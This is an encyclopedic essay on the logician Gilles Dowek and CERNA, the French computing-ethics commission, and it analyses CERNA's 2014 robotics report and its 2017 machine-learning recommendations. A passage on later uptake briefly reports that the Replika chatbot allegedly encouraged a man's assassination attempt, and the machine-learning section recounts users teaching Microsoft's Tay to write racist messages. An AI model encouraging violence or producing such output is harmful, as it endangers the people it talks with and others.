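# Gilles Dowek and CERNA, the French commission on research ethics in computing

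## Who Dowek was, what CERNA was and how it made its reports

Gilles Dowek (1966–2025) was a French logician and computer scientist. He worked at Inria, the French national research institute for computing, and taught at the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay. His main subject was formal proof, which is mathematics written so exactly that a program can check every step. A proof written for one such program usually can't be used in another. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek* (2024), this bothered him, and he founded an Inria team, Deducteam, to design languages that would bring the different systems together. He also worked on the safety of aerospace systems. According to his web page, he consulted for the National Institute of Aerospace, a laboratory of NASA's Langley centre, where he helped to develop, and prove correct, a system that detects when aircraft are on course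 to come too close and works out how they can avoid each other. He also wrote philosophical books, and in 2007 the Académie française gave him its grand prize for philosophy. He died on 21 July 2025, aged 58. In *Le temps d’un au revoir* (2025), the Société informatique de France (SIF), the French computing society, remembered him as an active member of several ethics committees. One of them was CERNA, a commission of nineteen people who gave advice on the ethics of research in computing.

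### Where CERNA came from

CERNA belonged to Allistene, an alliance that the main French public research bodies in computing formed in December 2009. Its founding members were Inria, the CNRS (the national centre for scientific research), the CEA (the atomic and alternative energy agency), the Institut Mines-Télécom (a group of engineering and management schools), and the national conferences of university presidents and of engineering-school directors. They wanted to agree on scientific priorities, write national research programmes around them, and work more closely with each other and with companies, but the alliance's stated objectives did not include ethics.

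The idea of an ethics committee for computing is slightly older than the alliance. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an artificial-intelligence researcher who later sat on CERNA, said in an interview with Froidevaux (2016), in *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique*, that Michel Cosnard, then head of Inria, had asked a few researchers for a report on the matter. Dowek wrote it with David Guiraud, Claude Kirchner, Daniel Le Métayer and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. The report is dated May 2009, and its title already proposed creating an ethics committee for digital science and technology. Meanwhile COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, had taken up the same subject on its own initiative. The COMETS working group met ten times over a year and held ten hearings, according to its coordinator, Mariani (2014), in *Pour une éthique de la Recherche en Sciences et Technologies de l’Information*.

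Ganascia, who was in the CNRS group, recalled that its members found out about the Inria report only when they were finishing their own. The two groups met and decided to present their work together, which they did in Paris on 11 January 2010. They concluded, among other things, that the digital sciences needed an ethics committee. Allistene set one up at the end of 2012.

Université Paris-Saclay credited Dowek with a part in the creation of CERNA, and the 2009 report is good evidence for it. His name comes first on that report, but the order is alphabetical. At least five of CERNA's nineteen members in 2014 had helped to write one of the two reports that led to it: Dowek and Kirchner on the Inria side, and Ganascia, Joseph Mariani and Jean-Michel Cornu on the CNRS side.

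Computer scientists came late to research ethics. France had had a national ethics committee for the life sciences since 1983. Ganascia admitted that until he had to prepare a talk in 2002, he thought ethics was a problem for biologists, doctors, chemists and physicists, while people in his own field worked only for the good of all. Max Dauchet, an emeritus professor at Lille and CERNA's first president, gave a harsher counterexample. Dauchet (2014) wrote in *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique* that in the 1930s the Netherlands recorded people's religious affiliation on IBM punch cards to fund the churches fairly, and that the cards later gave considerable help to the Nazi occupiers. He conceded that one could argue that informers with paper and pencil would have achieved the same result, but he still thought researchers could hardly disclaim responsibility.

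He was just as wary of leaving such questions to computer scientists. He wrote that if they alone decided what is ethical in the handling of big data, the public would rightly suspect them of setting themselves up as high priests. So half of CERNA's members came from technology and half from law, philosophy, sociology and the other human and social sciences.

CERNA covered research on hardware as well as software, and so included robotics, telecommunications and nanotechnology. Dauchet ruled out the uses of technology as a subject in themselves because there would be no end to them, so CERNA would not discuss, for example, whether Facebook is a good thing. He also did not intend it to deal with professional conduct. He took ethics to concern what knowledge is for and what its spread does to humanity, whereas a code of conduct covers how scientists should do their job.

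CERNA's first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014), lists the commission's missions in an annex. CERNA was to answer ethical questions from Allistene's coordinating committee or any member body, and to think about the ethics of digital research more generally. It was to make researchers aware of the ethical side of their work and see that students learned about it. It was also to explain the possible consequences of research to decision-makers and the public, and to suggest research topics, either to deepen ethical reflection or to make use of its results. Finally, it was to help researchers tell lawmakers what research needed, and to meet those needs responsibly, so to that extent it was an advocate for researchers as well as their adviser.

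### Advice in general, rulings on cases

None of this gave CERNA any power over a project. It was a consultative committee that published opinions on subjects that others referred to it or that it chose itself. Ganascia, who by 2016 was president of COMETS, a committee of the same type, described its force as purely moral.

An operational ethics committee, unlike CERNA, examines individual projects. It sits inside a research institution and reviews projects that raise a question of professional conduct or for which the institution could be held responsible. CERNA gave the example of COERLE, Inria's "operational committee for the assessment of legal and ethical risks". If an Inria team wanted to record children playing with a robot, COERLE could examine that particular experiment, whereas CERNA could only write about what researchers should consider before any experiment of that kind.

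The model for operational committees, as Ganascia explained it, comes from the National Institutes of Health in the United States, which did not want to check every project against its ethical rules and gave the task to the institutions whose laboratories it funded. The European Union adopted the same principle. By 2013 applicants for one of its starting grants had to fill in an ethics questionnaire of 26 items, about a dozen of which, Dauchet estimated, could concern a computing project. In France, the CNRS was still only considering creating operational committees in November 2016, two years after CERNA had recommended that research institutions set them up for the digital sciences.

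The separation is partly a French habit. CERNA noted that most foreign universities have a single committee that plays both roles. The same person could also do both kinds of work in turn. The national bioethics committee, CCNE, describes Claude Kirchner, who was Dowek's co-author in 2009, as a former president of COERLE and as president of CERNA.

### From referral to publication

CERNA described its procedure in the same annex, using the robotics report as the example. Work started with a referral, a written question from Allistene's coordinating committee or one of the member bodies. The robotics referral came from Allistene and is three short paragraphs long. In it, Allistene asked, among other things, how far and in what way researchers should build ethical constraints into a project when defining it and carrying it out.

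CERNA then formed a working group from a few of its members and some outsiders, choosing people with complementary skills. The robotics group had six people and was led by Raja Chatila, a roboticist. He and four others were members of CERNA, and the sixth, Laurence Devillers, was a professor at Paris-Sorbonne. They met once or twice a month, sometimes by audio link.

The group also held hearings on robotics with nine people, among them the technology director of the drone maker Parrot, the head of child and adolescent psychiatry at a large Paris hospital, a lawyer, and a lecturer from the Saint-Cyr military schools. The report lists their names and posts but does not show what each of them contributed, because CERNA had agreed with its speakers not to attach names to remarks, so that they could talk freely. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a given passage goes back to the manufacturer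 or to the psychiatrist.

CERNA met in full every two months, and at most of these meetings the group reported its progress for the members to discuss. When the group submitted a first version, the whole commission examined it closely and amended it. An opinion had to deal with general questions and could reflect disagreements among the members, as long as it reached clear conclusions. CERNA reported that the members adopted the robotics report unanimously, but this describes only that report. The annex contains no voting rule or account of what would have happened if a member had refused to agree.

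Once a report was adopted, the presidents of CERNA and Allistene had to agree to publish it, after consulting the alliance. Allistene could therefore put a question to CERNA and then have a say in whether the answer was published. This gave CERNA less independence than COMETS, whose opinions are routinely made public. The arrangement did no visible harm to the robotics report, which came out in November 2014 on the web and in a printing of a hundred copies.

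### Dowek's membership, and what it proves

Dowek is one of the nineteen members CERNA listed at the front of that report, which gives his posts at the time as research director at Inria and the institute's deputy scientific director. Dauchet used the word "representative" for only two members, one from the data-protection authority (CNIL) and one from the national bioethics committee, so Dowek's posts don't establish that he sat on CERNA as Inria's delegate.

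Dowek was still a member of CERNA on 23 May 2017, when he spoke at a public debate that Dauchet and the mathematician Stéphane Mallat organised at the Académie des sciences. The Académie's programme, *Les enjeux scientifiques de l'éthique du numérique* (2017), lists CERNA among his current memberships. Dowek listed it among his past memberships on his own page, but didn't say when he joined or left, and neither the 2014 report nor the 2017 programme gives those dates.

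Dowek was certainly a member of CERNA in November 2014 and in May 2017. He had probably joined by January 2014, and quite possibly at the start. Dauchet counted eight women and eleven men on the commission in January 2014, including one member from the CNIL and one from the bioethics committee. The list in the November report has the same makeup, so they are most likely the same people. Terms lasted three years and could be renewed once. Assuming CERNA kept to this rule, if Dowek joined at the end of 2012, he must have had a second term to be there in May 2017 and had to leave by the end of 2018. If he joined only in January 2014, he could have stayed until January 2020. By the time he last updated his page, in 2024 or later, he had left CERNA and sat on CNPEN, the national committee for digital ethics that came after it.

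Dowek's membership of CERNA is only weak evidence of what he wrote. A working group drafted each report, but the opinion was, in the commission's words, "that of the whole of CERNA". Dowek was one of the fourteen members, out of nineteen, who were not in the robotics working group. He may or may not have changed the text at the full meetings; the annex mentions amendments but doesn't name who proposed them. No member opposed the text, so he shares responsibility for its recommendations equally with the other eighteen.

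The recommendations are therefore CERNA's, and nobody can quote a line of the report as Dowek's. A seat in a working group would be evidence that a member helped with the drafting, but not that he wrote any particular passage. Evidence of Dowek's own opinions has to come from something he signed or said himself, such as his talk of May 2017. The programme mentions his membership of CERNA next to the summary of that talk, but the commission had not adopted the talk, and its arguments commit only Dowek.

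## The 2014 report on robotics research

In its referral, Allistene asked CERNA whether researchers are responsible for the actions of robots they design. It also asked CERNA to analyse the existing law and recommend changes. The rest of the referral concerns the limits of a robot's autonomy and decision-making power, and the simulation of emotions by machines. Allistene noted that robots for war, palliative care, childcare and entertainment already raised ethical problems.

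Raja Chatila led the group that drafted the report. Its other members were Max Dauchet, Laurence Devillers, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Alexei Grinbaum and Catherine Tessier. Dowek was not in the group, but he belonged to the commission that amended and adopted its draft.

CERNA declined to answer the legal part of Allistene's request. It thought that proposals for new law would be premature while the uses of robots were still emerging, and out of place in a report that wasn't meant to set norms. Instead it recommended that research institutions set up groups of researchers and lawyers to work on the legal questions (GEN-3). CERNA therefore did not tell Allistene who should pay when a robot injures someone, but it did address moral responsibility in the preamble.

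### Shared responsibility and no fixed rules

In the preamble, CERNA argued that scientists can't predict well what their research will lead to, because people adopt digital inventions quickly and in ways that nobody planned. It concluded that researchers have all the more reason to keep thinking about how their work changes society, and that they share in a collective responsibility for those changes.

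CERNA chose not to write a code because of the same unpredictability. It expected fixed norms to be obsolete soon, and wanted to encourage researchers to stay alert to ethical questions as their work went along. The six drafters later gave an example in *Ethics in Robotics Research*, an English summary of the report (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017). In the early days of the car, it was hard to imagine even the concept of a traffic jam, and they thought drones might bring similar surprises.

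This answer to Allistene's question amounts to "partly, together with others", and CERNA did not specify anyone's share. The shares are harder to work out because the recommendations are addressed to "the researcher", which CERNA explained also stands for scientific communities and institutions. A recommendation could therefore apply to a doctoral student, a laboratory or the whole of Inria.

### What counted as a robot

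CERNA defined a robot as a physical machine that acquires data through sensors, interprets the data to produce knowledge, decides on and plans actions, and carries them out in the physical world. A robot may also communicate or learn from experience, but need not.

An automatic metro is not a robot by this definition, because it only speeds up and brakes along a track. An aircraft's autopilot isn't one either, because it corrects for the wind but can't choose another destination. A fully driverless car is a robot, but surgical robots are not complete robots, because the surgeon controls every movement.

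The definition excludes pure software, such as trading programs and conversational agents. CERNA thought these raised ethical questions of a different kind, common to all of computing. It also set aside the effects of robots on the organisation of work, which it called important but outside its subject. It saw no specific ethical question for researchers working on industrial robots, which had operated under strict protocols for decades.

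Even CERNA's members didn't always keep to these limits. *Les robots et la loi* (Le Déaut and Sido, 2016) records a parliamentary hearing of December 2015 at which Claude Kirchner, one of the nineteen, spoke about trading robots and said he had landed at Orly in fog the evening before "inside an autonomous robot". Chatila spoke next and brought the discussion back to physical machines.

### The recommendations

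The report contains 26 recommendations in four families: nine general ones (GEN), seven on autonomy (AUT), six on the imitation of living things and on emotion (IVI), and four on the repair and augmentation of humans (RAH).

CERNA considered that its general recommendations applied to all digital research. Under GEN-1, researchers who speak in public about a social question connected with their work must separate their expert statements from their personal opinions. A roboticist can say as an expert how often a program mistakes one object for another, but can say only as a personal opinion whether that error rate is acceptable in a weapon. CERNA applied the rule to predictions of a "posthuman" species, half human and half robot, on which roboticists should comment as experts only within their professional competence.

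In GEN-2, CERNA recommended that institutions create operational ethics committees for digital research. In GEN-4, it recommended that institutions also support their researchers, and that researchers take a project to the committee "if necessary". GEN-7 is about projects that could have a large effect on users' lives. Researchers should discuss these with the people concerned from the design stage, before making the main technical choices. One of CERNA's examples was a telepresence robot that stands in for an absent pupil or colleague, and so may change how people behave in a classroom or an office. The weak point of GEN-7 is that the researcher decides whether the effect is likely to be large enough to call for this discussion.

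The other general recommendations concern personal data, protection against hacking, documentation and restraint in public statements. Hacking was a practical worry because experimenters had already shown they could take control of a pacemaker or an insulin pump remotely.

In the IVI family, CERNA asked researchers to consider whether a robot needs to look alive or provoke emotions (IVI-1), and how it might affect a user's ability to socialise (IVI-3) or a small child's emotional development (IVI-4). It noted that people become attached even to mine-clearing robots and vacuum cleaners, which have no emotional functions, and that few long-term experiments had followed people living with companion robots. It called a robot's expression of emotion a decoy, and wanted researchers to be careful when they talked about it (IVI-6). In a 2012 European survey that CERNA cited, people rated the idea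 of a robot minding their children or elderly parents at 2.0 out of 10 (1.5 among the French), and a robot that helped them at work at 6.1.

The RAH recommendations start from medical ethics, which CERNA thought should govern artificial limbs and organs as it governs other treatment. Augmentation is different because the person was already healthy. The same exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the body, can help a paralysed patient or make a soldier stronger. For augmentation, CERNA held that the device must be removable without the person losing any original function (RAH-3), and that researchers should consider how it would affect relations between people who have it and people who don't (RAH-4).

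### Who controls the robot

The autonomy recommendations depend on a distinction between operators and users. An operator, such as a surgeon or a soldier, has been trained to control the robot in a field he or she knows, but is not a roboticist. A user has had no such training. In both cases, CERNA wanted researchers to study the robot and the person as one system.

Under AUT-1, researchers must ask when the human may or must take over from the machine, and when the machine may take over from the human, for example from an operator under severe stress. Under AUT-2, they must make sure that the robot makes no decision without the operator's knowledge, so that the operator is never mistaken about the robot's state. AUT-3 concerns trust bias, which is operators' tendency to rely on whatever the robot decides, and the "moral buffer", a loss of the sense of responsibility when a screen and a long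 distance separate people from the effects of their actions.

AUT-4 and AUT-5 cover the limits of the software, including how well it can tell similar situations apart. In AUT-6, CERNA asked for an analysis of every state that the human and the robot can reach together, taking failures on both sides into account. Under AUT-7, researchers must build in tracing tools that make it possible to explain the robot's behaviour at different levels for experts, operators and users.

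All seven come up in the case study on armed robots. In 2014 people operated these machines remotely, and the decision to fire went through the chain of command. CERNA thought it "not impossible" that onboard software would one day assess a situation and fire with no human involved. It listed possible problems, including errors of perception, the difficulty of programming moral judgement, and operators who trust the machine too much or stop feeling responsible. It also saw one advantage, that an operator far from danger may stay calmer. The drafters were less hesitant by 2017, when Grinbaum and colleagues thought it very likely that operators would share decisions with military and surveillance robots, and possible that they would delegate them entirely.

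CERNA asked on what basis an armed machine would decide to open fire, but did not answer the question. It did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons or for any particular limit on them. It also did not mention GEN-7 in this case study, although the people with the most at stake are those the robot might shoot, and no laboratory is likely to consult them.

### A car that hands back control

CERNA wrote only a paragraph on self-driving cars. It noted that even if they became safer than human drivers on average, a car would sometimes have to either hit a pedestrian or endanger its passenger. It said that scientists should inform that choice, but society as a whole should make it. CERNA did not apply the seven autonomy recommendations to cars, so the following case is only an illustration. A car is driving itself on a motorway in heavy rain. Its cameras lose the lane markings, and it signals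 to the driver to take over.

Under CERNA's glossary, a driver is an operator if the driving licence includes training in switching the autonomous functions on and off. In that case, the designers have to settle in advance when the driver may take the wheel, when he or she must, and whether the car may ever prevent this, for example because the driver has just woken up (AUT-1). The display has to make it obvious whether the driver or the car is steering, because a driver with a hand resting on the wheel may think the car is still steering when it has stopped (AUT-2). After a hundred uneventful trips, even a trained driver may stop watching the road (AUT-3). The designers should know how well the cameras work in rain (AUT-4) and whether the software can tell a lane marking from a shiny strip of tar (AUT-5). The states they must analyse include the one in which the car has given up control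 and the driver hasn't taken it (AUT-6). The car should also record what its sensors registered, when the alert sounded and when the driver reacted, so that investigators can find out what failed (AUT-7).

Without the training, a driver in the same car and the same rain is a user. This driver may not know what the alert means or how many seconds are left, so the designers can't count on the right reaction. They may have to make the car slow down and stop by itself if the driver doesn't react. The explanation afterwards has to be simpler too.

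CERNA's wording doesn't fit this driver very well. AUT-2, AUT-3 and AUT-6 mention only the operator, although an untrained person needs their protection more. This was probably an oversight, since CERNA wrote about the trust of "the human" in general in its introduction to these recommendations. The difference between operator and user also depends here on the rules for driving licences, which the designers don't control, so it would be prudent of them to design for the user.

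### How far tracing can go

In AUT-7, CERNA conceded that explanations may be limited, and it gave its reasons in the glossary. If a robot went round an obstacle on the left, one should be able to trace the calculation that led to this. But explaining a program's result is hard in general, because the result depends on input data that may be imprecise and on numerical constants in the program whose effects are hard to make explicit. CERNA also wrote that computability theory, the branch of logic about what programs can and cannot compute, implies that such an explanation is not always possible.

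CERNA's report named no theorem. The best-known result of this kind is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Later results extend this to most other questions about what programs do. These results rule out a method that works for all programs, but they don't prevent anyone from recording every step of one run that has ended, which is closer to what an accident investigator needs. CERNA's remark is therefore a little imprecise, and the practical obstacles it listed probably matter more for robots. Nothing connects the passage with Dowek, although its subject might suggest that a logician wrote it.

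### Can anyone enforce a question?

In six of the 26 recommendations, including AUT-1, researchers have to "ask themselves" something. An obvious objection is that nobody can enforce these recommendations. A researcher who thinks for a minute about what a robot might do to children and then changes nothing has complied with IVI-4, and nobody could show otherwise.

CERNA's main defence, given in the preamble, is that firm rules would soon be out of date. Leaving AUT-1 as a question also has some merit. In *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics*, his slides for a workshop in Vienna, Chatila (2015) turned it into a rule: always enable human takeover. Just above this, he noted that an operator under stress can't make good decisions. The rule would let a panicking driver take the wheel, a case that AUT-1 leaves for the designers to think about.

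The argument about obsolescence is a reason not to fix the answers in advance, but an institution could still require researchers to write down their answers and show them to someone. CERNA came close to this in IVI-5, where it asked for a design and evaluation protocol for robots that may cause attachment. Some of its recommendations are already firm enough to check, such as the ones calling for tracing tools in robots and for exoskeletons that come off without harm.

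CERNA also relied on operational committees, because a committee can question researchers and insist on a reply. It made consultation compulsory in two cases. Researchers aiming at a near-perfect resemblance to a living being had to consult their institution's committee (IVI-2), and those working on reparative or assistive robots had to seek the opinion of medical ethics committees (RAH-1). For other projects, researchers were to consult their institution's committee, if it had one, "if necessary". Inria had COERLE, and Tessier was a member, according to CNRS News. GEN-2 was itself only advice, so the recommendations had only as much force as each institution chose to give them.

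### Who took it up

Much of the visible uptake of the report came from the people who wrote it. All six drafters signed the 2017 article, which presented the recommendations to an international readership of engineers in a magazine of the IEEE, a large professional association. Grinbaum and colleagues also assured readers that the recommendations "do not impinge on the freedom of research". *Design and uses of robots*, a reference article for engineers published by Techniques de l'Ingénieur, draws heavily on CERNA's work, but its author, Tessier, was also one of the drafters. She cited the article as her own in *Éthique et robots* (2017), when she presented CERNA's recommendations at a workshop.

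In March 2015 the member of parliament Jacques Cresta asked, in *Question écrite n° 75998*, who would be liable for harm done by a robot: the researcher, the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner or the robot itself. He believed that CERNA was studying the legal recognition of robots, the sort of question it had declined to address four months earlier. The government replied in November that a working group for its national robotics plan had proposed building on existing work, notably CERNA's. The reply did not mention any particular recommendation.

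Three of the five speakers on the opening panel of the December 2015 hearing were members of CERNA. Kirchner, who had also suggested the day's themes, cited the report. He then asked how anyone would determine responsibility after an accident with an autonomous car, and hoped that the lawyers could help. CNPEN, the committee that followed CERNA, included an annex on legal liability for such accidents in an opinion on automated vehicles (CNPEN, 2023).

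The most substantial endorsement came ten years after the report, from COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS. Its *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024) supports the recommendations of CERNA and others, and repeats several of them, such as the call to examine whether robots should have a human form. The endorsement was not fully independent, since Chatila and Ganascia were in the five-person working group, and one of its two rapporteurs, Catherine Pelachaud, had spoken at CERNA's hearings. This makes it more striking that the group found very few institutions, learned societies or researchers in its own field had fully taken on board the ethical issues of making users more "engaged" with these machines. COMETS gave no figures, but the finding suggests that the questions in the IVI family had not become routine.

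COMETS also counted chatbots as social robots, and several of its most worrying examples involved only software. In one, a man tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in December 2021, allegedly encouraged by a virtual friend on the app Replika. CERNA had excluded conversational agents from its definition of a robot, so its recommendations on attachment would not have applied to the people who built Replika.

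## The 2017 report on machine learning

Dowek very probably helped to draft CERNA's report on machine learning, which the commission published in French in 2017 as *Éthique de la recherche en apprentissage machine*. Kirchner and Larrus cite the English edition, *Research Ethics in Machine Learning*, with the date February 2018.

The evidence for Dowek's part in the report is a slide by Christine Balagué, a professor at the Institut Mines-Télécom and a member of CERNA, who spoke about algorithms in health care at a workshop in Toulouse. Her slides, *L'éthique des algorithmes en santé* (2017), introduce the report with a list of eight names: Laurence Devillers, Max Dauchet, Alexei Grinbaum, Dowek, Danièle Bourcier, Raja Chatila, Serge Abiteboul and Nozha Boujemaa. She dated the slides 4 July 2017, six weeks after Dowek's lecture at the Académie des sciences, and noted that the report was available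 on CERNA's website.

Balagué didn't explain what the eight had done. They were most likely the working group, since the list is far shorter than CERNA's membership and doesn't include her. Chatila, Dauchet, Devillers and Grinbaum had also drafted the robotics report. Devillers may have led the work, because her name comes first in a list that isn't alphabetical.

This evidence is stronger than that for the robotics report, but it still doesn't connect Dowek with any particular passage. He returned to the subject in his own name in the abstract of a 2020 talk, *Machine learning et éthique*, where he wrote that values such as privacy, transparency and intelligibility needed rethinking. The report deals with all of these, but so did most writing on the ethics of AI by then.

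Balagué's slides also contain the text of all 16 recommendations. This text has some repeated words and typos, and she may have worked from a draft, so the published wording could differ in places.

### Learning without a specification

A programmer normally starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then tests or proves that the program meets it. Dowek's work on air traffic followed this method, because a requirement such as "these two aircraft must stay so many miles apart" is easy to turn into a formula. Nobody can write such a formula for "this scan shows an early tumour". Developers instead collect thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled, and a learning program adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The resulting program may work well on new scans, but developers have no full specification to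 check it against.

According to EPSF (2023), the French rail-safety agency, engineers can show that a classical program is safe by verifying that its rules, which people wrote, are complete and correctly coded, but that check alone can't establish the safety of a learned model. In CNIL's *Compte rendu table ronde éthique et numérique les algorithmes en débat* (2025), the record of a round table, one speaker said that a main advantage of machine learning is that developers can reproduce a behaviour quickly without having to understand the phenomenon behind it. Balagué called this "learning without understanding".

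A 2019 article about CERNA in *POLÉTHIS*, the newsletter of Université Paris-Saclay's ethics council, lists the difficulties the commission saw in machine learning systems. Their behaviour is hard to explain, uncertain and not always reproducible. It is also harder to work out who is responsible for it, because between the designer and the user there is now what CERNA called the trainer, the person who chooses the data and feeds them to the system.

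The 16 recommendations fall under six themes: data (DON, from the French *données*), autonomy (AUT), explainability and evaluation (EXP), decisions (DEC), consent (CON) and responsibility (RES). CERNA reused the AUT codes from its robotics report but changed their content. Under the new AUT-1, a system's ability to learn must not mislead the user about the system's state. The similar recommendation in the robotics report protected only trained operators.

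### The trainer's responsibility for data

Under DON-1, designers and trainers must monitor the quality of the training data and how they collect it, for as long as the system runs. Trainers are responsible for any bias in the data, especially if the system keeps learning during use. To check for bias, they must rely on measuring tools that, CERNA admitted, "still remain to be developed".

CERNA made trainers responsible for something they couldn't yet measure properly. Bias can also get into a system unintentionally. CNRS News gave the example of GloVe, a language program. Researchers found in 2017 that it had learned racist and sexist stereotypes from ordinary human writing. Under DON-1, a trainer who picks such texts in good faith is still responsible. This seems harsh, but the trainer is better placed than anyone else to look for the problem. CERNA also supported TransAlgo, a French platform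 for assessing the transparency and accountability of algorithms.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a system learns in use. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within a day users had taught it to write racist messages. CERNA noted in DON-3 that users can be trainers. On that reading, these users shared responsibility for the messages with Microsoft, which had decided to let strangers train Tay.

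Under DON-2, trainers should choose data that respect the diversity of the cultures or groups who will use the system. Under DON-4, the robotics report's tracing requirement extends to the learning process, and the traces, which are themselves data, need the same ethical care.

### Two hundred applicants

In DON-3, CERNA asked trainers to consider which variables could be socially discriminating, such as ethnicity, sex and age. It advised them not to store these variables or regenerate them by programming. Results can still be unequal when trainers follow this advice.

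Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the same employer. Ninety of the A applicants live in district 1 and ten in district 2. The numbers are reversed for group B. A model that has no information about the groups learns from past hiring to accept 60% of applicants from district 1 and 20% from district 2.

| | Accepted from district 1 | Accepted from district 2 | Accepted in total |
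|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 56 of 100 |
| Group B | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 24 of 100 |

The model treats both groups alike within each district, but overall it accepts more than twice as many people from group A, because the district largely substitutes for the missing variable.

Something similar happened with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Loi and Christen recount that the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores and found that, among people who did not reoffend within two years, the program had given African Americans significantly higher risk scores than whites, although it did not use race to calculate them.

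CERNA's recommendations offer the employer some help. A trainer who follows the first half of DON-3 would ask whether "district" is a discriminating variable, and might remove it. Removing it makes the model less accurate only if the district has some bearing on the job, for instance because night-shift workers have to live nearby. Even without the district, the applicants' schools or previous employers may reveal their group almost as well.

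The ban on regenerating variables might also apply, because anyone who guesses "A" for district 1 and "B" for district 2 is correct for 180 of the 200 applicants. But CERNA's phrase "by programming" suggests a deliberate reconstruction, which nobody in the example has attempted.

The more serious difficulty is that DON-3 can conflict with DON-1. To discover that the model accepts 56 people from one group and 24 from the other, the trainer has to know who belongs to which group. If the employer never stored this information, the model remains biased and nobody can prove it. DON-2 has the same problem, since a trainer can't check that the data reflect a diverse population without knowing something about the people in them. CERNA may have meant only that the model itself should not retain these variables. In that case, it would be sensible to keep the group data in a separate, protected file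 and use them only for audits. DON-3 would have been better if CERNA had explained this.

None of the recommendations specifies how large a gap the trainer may accept. The closest is EXP-3, which calls for researchers to work with specialists in fields such as medicine and law to help society develop standards and test protocols.

### Performance against explanation

Under EXP-1, researchers are to consider the implications of a learned system that people may be unable to interpret. They must weigh performance against explainability according to the system's use, and explain the compromise in the documentation for trainers and users.

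The right balance between accuracy and explainability depends on the use. Suppose that a short list of readable rules identifies 88% of skin cancers and a neural network identifies 93%, with equally few false alarms. Many patients would choose the network, even without reasons for its results. Hardly anyone needs reasons for a film recommendation. But someone whose bank refuses them a loan needs reasons, both to contest the refusal and to know what to change. CNRS News wrote that no one will accept such a refusal on the grounds that "connection 42" of the network came out below 0.2.

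CERNA assumed a compromise between a model's accuracy and its explainability, which is often necessary. But with data that fit in a table, such as loan records, a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complicated one, so researchers should compare the two before they give up on explanations.

They can also try to explain the network after the fact. Chatila told CNRS News that DARPA, the American military research agency, and others were funding research on this. In the same article, another researcher, Konieczny, doubted that it would get far because he didn't see how anyone could derive concepts from purely numerical calculations. CERNA didn't take sides, but in EXP-2 it asked researchers to describe the limits of their "explanation heuristics", methods that give an approximate account of why a system produced a result. This is useful because an approximate explanation can be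 convincing but wrong.

### Advice that turns into a decision

DEC-1 concerns systems meant to advise a person. The designer must make sure that no bias turns a result automatically into a decision when the specification provided for human intervention. The designer must also beware of people becoming dependent on the machine's decisions.

A program's advice can become a decision in two ways. Suppose a bank's program recommends refusing a loan and an employee is meant to confirm it. If the software sends the refusal letter unless the employee objects within an hour, the loan is refused whenever the employee is away for that hour. The designer can fix that. The second case is much harder to fix: an employee who has 200 files a day and has learned that the program is usually right confirms every recommendation, although the records show that a human decided each case.

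Balagué's slides included a real system, a chatbot made by the start-up Babylon Health. In January 2017 the British National Health Service launched a six-month trial of it, covering 1.2 million people, as an alternative to the telephone line for less urgent calls. The chatbot asked patients questions in order to sort them and was not meant to replace the doctor. But if a patient reads that the problem isn't urgent and stays at home, no doctor sees the case, and the chatbot's sorting serves as the medical decision.

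DEC-1 has a large gap. It applies only where the specification already provides for a human, so it does not bind a designer who plans a fully automatic system from the start. That designer would still have to follow DEC-2, which requires results to be as interpretable as possible for the people they affect, with experts helping to explain and verify the system's behaviour.

### Consent and the declaration of limits

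Under CON-1, researchers should make it possible to use a system with or without its ability to learn, and give users at least one overall control over the source of the data it learns from. Someone with a voice assistant at home could then have it answer questions without learning from the family's conversations. This matters for a product as common as Amazon's Alexa, which, according to Balagué, was in 20% of American homes.

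CON-1 must refer to learning that continues during use, because switching learning off can't make a system unlearn its original training. It therefore does little for a patient whose hospital uses a finished model, or for the people whose records were used to train that model. Another drawback is that if most users turn learning off, the system stops improving for everyone, or may improve only for the kinds of people who leave it on. CERNA seems to have had such collective effects in mind in CON-3, where it warned that systems that keep learning, particularly in networks, raise questions about the consent of society as well as of the user.

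CON-2 is stricter than GEN-7, its counterpart in the robotics report. Researchers must deliberate from the design stage with any people or groups they have identified as likely to be influenced, whereas GEN-7 applied only where the effect could be large. In the hiring example, this could mean talking to people from district 2 before training the model.

The two recommendations on responsibility deal with what happens after something goes wrong. Under RES-1, researchers must build in controls on the data, how the software runs and the reasoning it follows, so that others can work out who is responsible. If the hiring model starts to reject everyone from district 2, the employer needs to be able to tell whether the cause is an error in the code, a bad batch of data or a setting that someone in personnel changed.

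Under RES-2, the researcher must document, sincerely and completely, the known limits on tracing a system's decision back to its source code or learning process. This documentation also serves as a declaration of which uses the designer considers normal. If the declaration is missing or late, the designer may bear additional responsibility.

Suppose a designer declares that a program is for sorting applications for shop jobs, that nobody has tested it on anything else, and that its rankings come from the learning process and can't be traced to any rule in the code. If a company then uses it to choose whom to dismiss, the company should bear most of the blame. The same declaration would look like an excuse if the designer wrote it only after the dismissals. Unlike most of the recommendations, RES-2 therefore gives designers a selfish reason to be honest early.

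Designers have to declare only the limits they know, so a designer who runs few tests has little to declare. DON-1 and RES-1 partly make up for this by requiring checks while the system is in use. The idea of normal uses works better for a hiring program than for today's general-purpose language models, whose makers sell them for almost any use. Since its advice had no legal force, CERNA could only predict that responsibility would follow or recommend that it should, and courts were free to disagree.

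### Leaving out science fiction

CERNA decided to consider "only scientifically plausible possibilities", explaining in the English edition that science-fiction scenarios might cause confusion. The same concern appears in AUT-2, where CERNA asked researchers who speak publicly about the autonomy of learning systems to explain the systems' behaviour without encouraging irrational interpretations.

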